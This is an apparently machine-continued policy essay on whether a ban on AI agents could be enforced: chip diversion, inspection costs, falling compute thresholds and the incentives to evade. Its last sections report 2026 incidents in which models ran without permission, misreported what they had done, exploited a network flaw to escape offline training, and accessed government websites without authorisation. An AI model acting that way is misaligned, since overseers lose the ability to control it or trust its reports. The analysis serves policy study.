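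Existing controls on chip exports show how much gets past enforcement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that smugglers had diverted chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Investigators and reporters had therefore found evidence of about 45% of the diverted computing power on the median estimate, and less than a fifth at the top of the range. Much of this evidence presumably emerged after the chips had gone, and a documented shipment doesn't always lead to the buyer being punished. The yearly chance of punishment is therefore likely to be well below 45%.

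A ban on agents is also difficult to enforce because an inspector who finds the chips still has to work out what they are doing. Scher and colleagues would limit training but let people keep running existing models, so their inspectors would try to tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. An agent and a bounded service would both look like an existing model running. One method Scher and Thiergart favour would limit the flow of data between groups of chips, which would make large training runs impractical. A model could still produce text under that limit, so an agent could keep running too.

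To distinguish agents from services, inspectors would need records of who started each task. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring models in use critical to many policies but difficult, because it has to cover every copy of the model. Inspectors could also compare a company's declared work with what it plausibly needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Inspectors would have similar questions for a company that reported millions of service tasks but could name few customers.

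The same work points out that a project spread across many small sites would probably involve many accomplices. Inspectors could therefore rely on interviews and whistleblowers even where they couldn't find the hardware. These methods would help much more against a laboratory with hundreds of staff than against the owner of an online shop.

### What inspection might cost

As of late 2026, there was no known estimate of the total cost of such a system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives some idea of the scale. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

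Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. Monitoring all of them would be roughly as large a task as the IAEA's. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, or 14 to 43 times as many sites as the IAEA monitors. Many of these have no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that before excluding them.

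Keeping one inspector on site at all hours takes about five full-time employees. If each costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), staffing a site costs $1 million a year. Inspecting all the large data centres would then cost between $335 million and $1.3 billion a year, and the upper figure is about what Anthropic took in each week in the third quarter of 2026. Covering every site above 0.1 megawatts would cost $10 billion to $30 billion a year. Scher and colleagues would avoid much of this expense by moving small groups of chips into larger shared facilities, where the owners could still use them remotely.

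Governments could therefore afford to watch the largest operators, as long as inspectors could tell what the chips were being used for. The cost rises steeply as inspectors have to cover smaller sites.

### How the burden changes over time

That size is likely to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to cover sites a third as large every year. Researchers disagree about the rate, as the section on AI research explained, and the answer makes a large difference to how long a chip register would work:

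| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time for the threshold to fall from 10,000 H100s to 16 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 16 years |
| 3 times | 6 years |
| 10 times | Less than 3 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. One study attributes a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing power needed for training to a single invention, the transformer, the design behind current language models. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous systems, so they would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make the restriction easier to monitor. The restriction would also prohibit some research that could improve the AI services that remain legal.

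The hardware threshold matters less for small users because they don't need to train anything. An evader can start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained network for anyone to run. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft treaty's training limit by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, and their treaty would prohibit only large amounts of further training. Each better open-weight model released before a ban would permanently raise the value of the agents that small users could run.

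Cheaper computing has less effect on what such a user gains. In the labour example, the agent uses slightly more computing than the service, so halving the price of computing would widen the gap from $45 to $47.50 per task and raise the firm's yearly gain from $450,000 to $475,000. The main effect would be to make detection harder, because more people could run an agent on unregistered hardware.

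Better services within the law reduce the enforcement needed. When a firm may skip checks that aren't worth their cost, the gap falls to $15 per task and the yearly gain to $150,000. At a 5% chance of punishment, the penalty needed falls from $9 million to $3 million. If the firm can lose only $2 million, the required chance of punishment falls from 22.5% to 7.5%. For the 200,000 firms, inspectors would need to carry out 15,000 inspections a year instead of 45,000, saving $600 million. A regulator could achieve these reductions by dropping an unnecessary rule or approving a better service.

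### Licensing more capable services

The drawback is that a more capable service is also a better component for an agent assembled from legal services. If a new service reduces the cost of assembly by more than it narrows the gap, licensing it increases the incentive to evade.

The outcome depends on the work, as these invented figures show:

| | Firm with routine tasks | Owner of an online shop |
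|---|---|---|
| Yearly gap before licensing | $450,000 | $700,000 |
| Cost of assembling an agent | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| **Net gain from evasion** | **$420,000** | **$640,000** |
| Yearly gap after licensing | $150,000 | $670,000 |
| Cost of assembling an agent | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Net gain from evasion** | **$140,000** | **$660,000** |

The routine firm's incentive falls by two thirds, because the new service does nearly everything the firm wants from an agent. The shop owner's incentive rises slightly. The service handles each task better, but the owner still has to choose the next one, and automating that choice now costs less.

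Licensing is therefore most useful for services that complete a whole job someone would otherwise give to an agent. A service that managed a three-month sales campaign within a fixed budget would narrow the shop owner's gap more than one that only wrote better advertisements, but it would also be closer to an agent itself. A licence could require a person to approve each new campaign and the supplier to record who started it.

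Such records would also increase the chance of detection, since suppliers see far more of what their customers do than any inspector could. However, only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. These checks wouldn't cover someone running an open-weight model on their own machine. But if the best lawful services were much better than the open models, that person would have to give up quality to avoid the records, which would reduce the gain from evasion.

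### Whether the incentives make a ban unworkable

Gwern's view that a world without agents would be unstable seems strongest when applied to AI laboratories and states. A laboratory's gain from secretly using agents could compound while the penalty stayed the same. States might not trust one another to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the agreement in other countries, the next competitor might catch up in only a couple of years. They recognise that leaders who suspected a secret project might prefer to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

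Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still judge a ban technically sufficient if governments adopted their proposal now, though they accept that the political will is missing. The 2025 draft of the proposal, which has the same title, cites as precedents arms treaties under which states gave up weapons they already had. The naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of large warships, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. These examples show that rivals can give up military advantages together, but warships and missiles are much easier to count than copies of a program. The naval limits also collapsed when Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

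Companies sometimes give up gains too, as Anthropic did when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. The events of 2026 are more relevant because they involved systems that acted too independently. In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had designed the model to do long, difficult jobs with little human involvement. In tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and failed to report accurately what it had done. Training the model to be more persistent also risked making it exceed its authority.

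Separately, another OpenAI model exploited a network flaw during a training run on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, although the model was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic had also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks over the summer.

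These decisions count against the claim that competition will always force companies to build and release more autonomous systems. OpenAI held back a nearly finished product despite having strong rivals. But the pauses were temporary and partial. OpenAI had launched two other models the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It later launched GPT-6.2 Astra. A company loses far less by delaying one release for a few weeks or months than by giving up agents for good.

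The pauses were also voluntary, and OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Florida, which was already suing the company, had asked a court to stop it from developing new models without further safeguards. An OpenAI executive was due to appear before a government committee in Australia. A model that ignores its instructions and misreports its actions is also a poor product, so the company may have expected to lose money by selling it. If these reasons made the expected cost of going ahead exceed the gain, OpenAI behaved as the deterrence condition predicts. The pauses would then suggest that lawsuits and angry customers can deter a large company, but not that it would obey a ban when an agent worked well and nobody was monitoring compliance.

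A regulator would also have learned of these problems largely from the company itself, and a firm breaking a ban would have no reason to report them. OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation. One of these incidents took place in June, but the company didn't notify Australia until September, in an email to a public mailbox.
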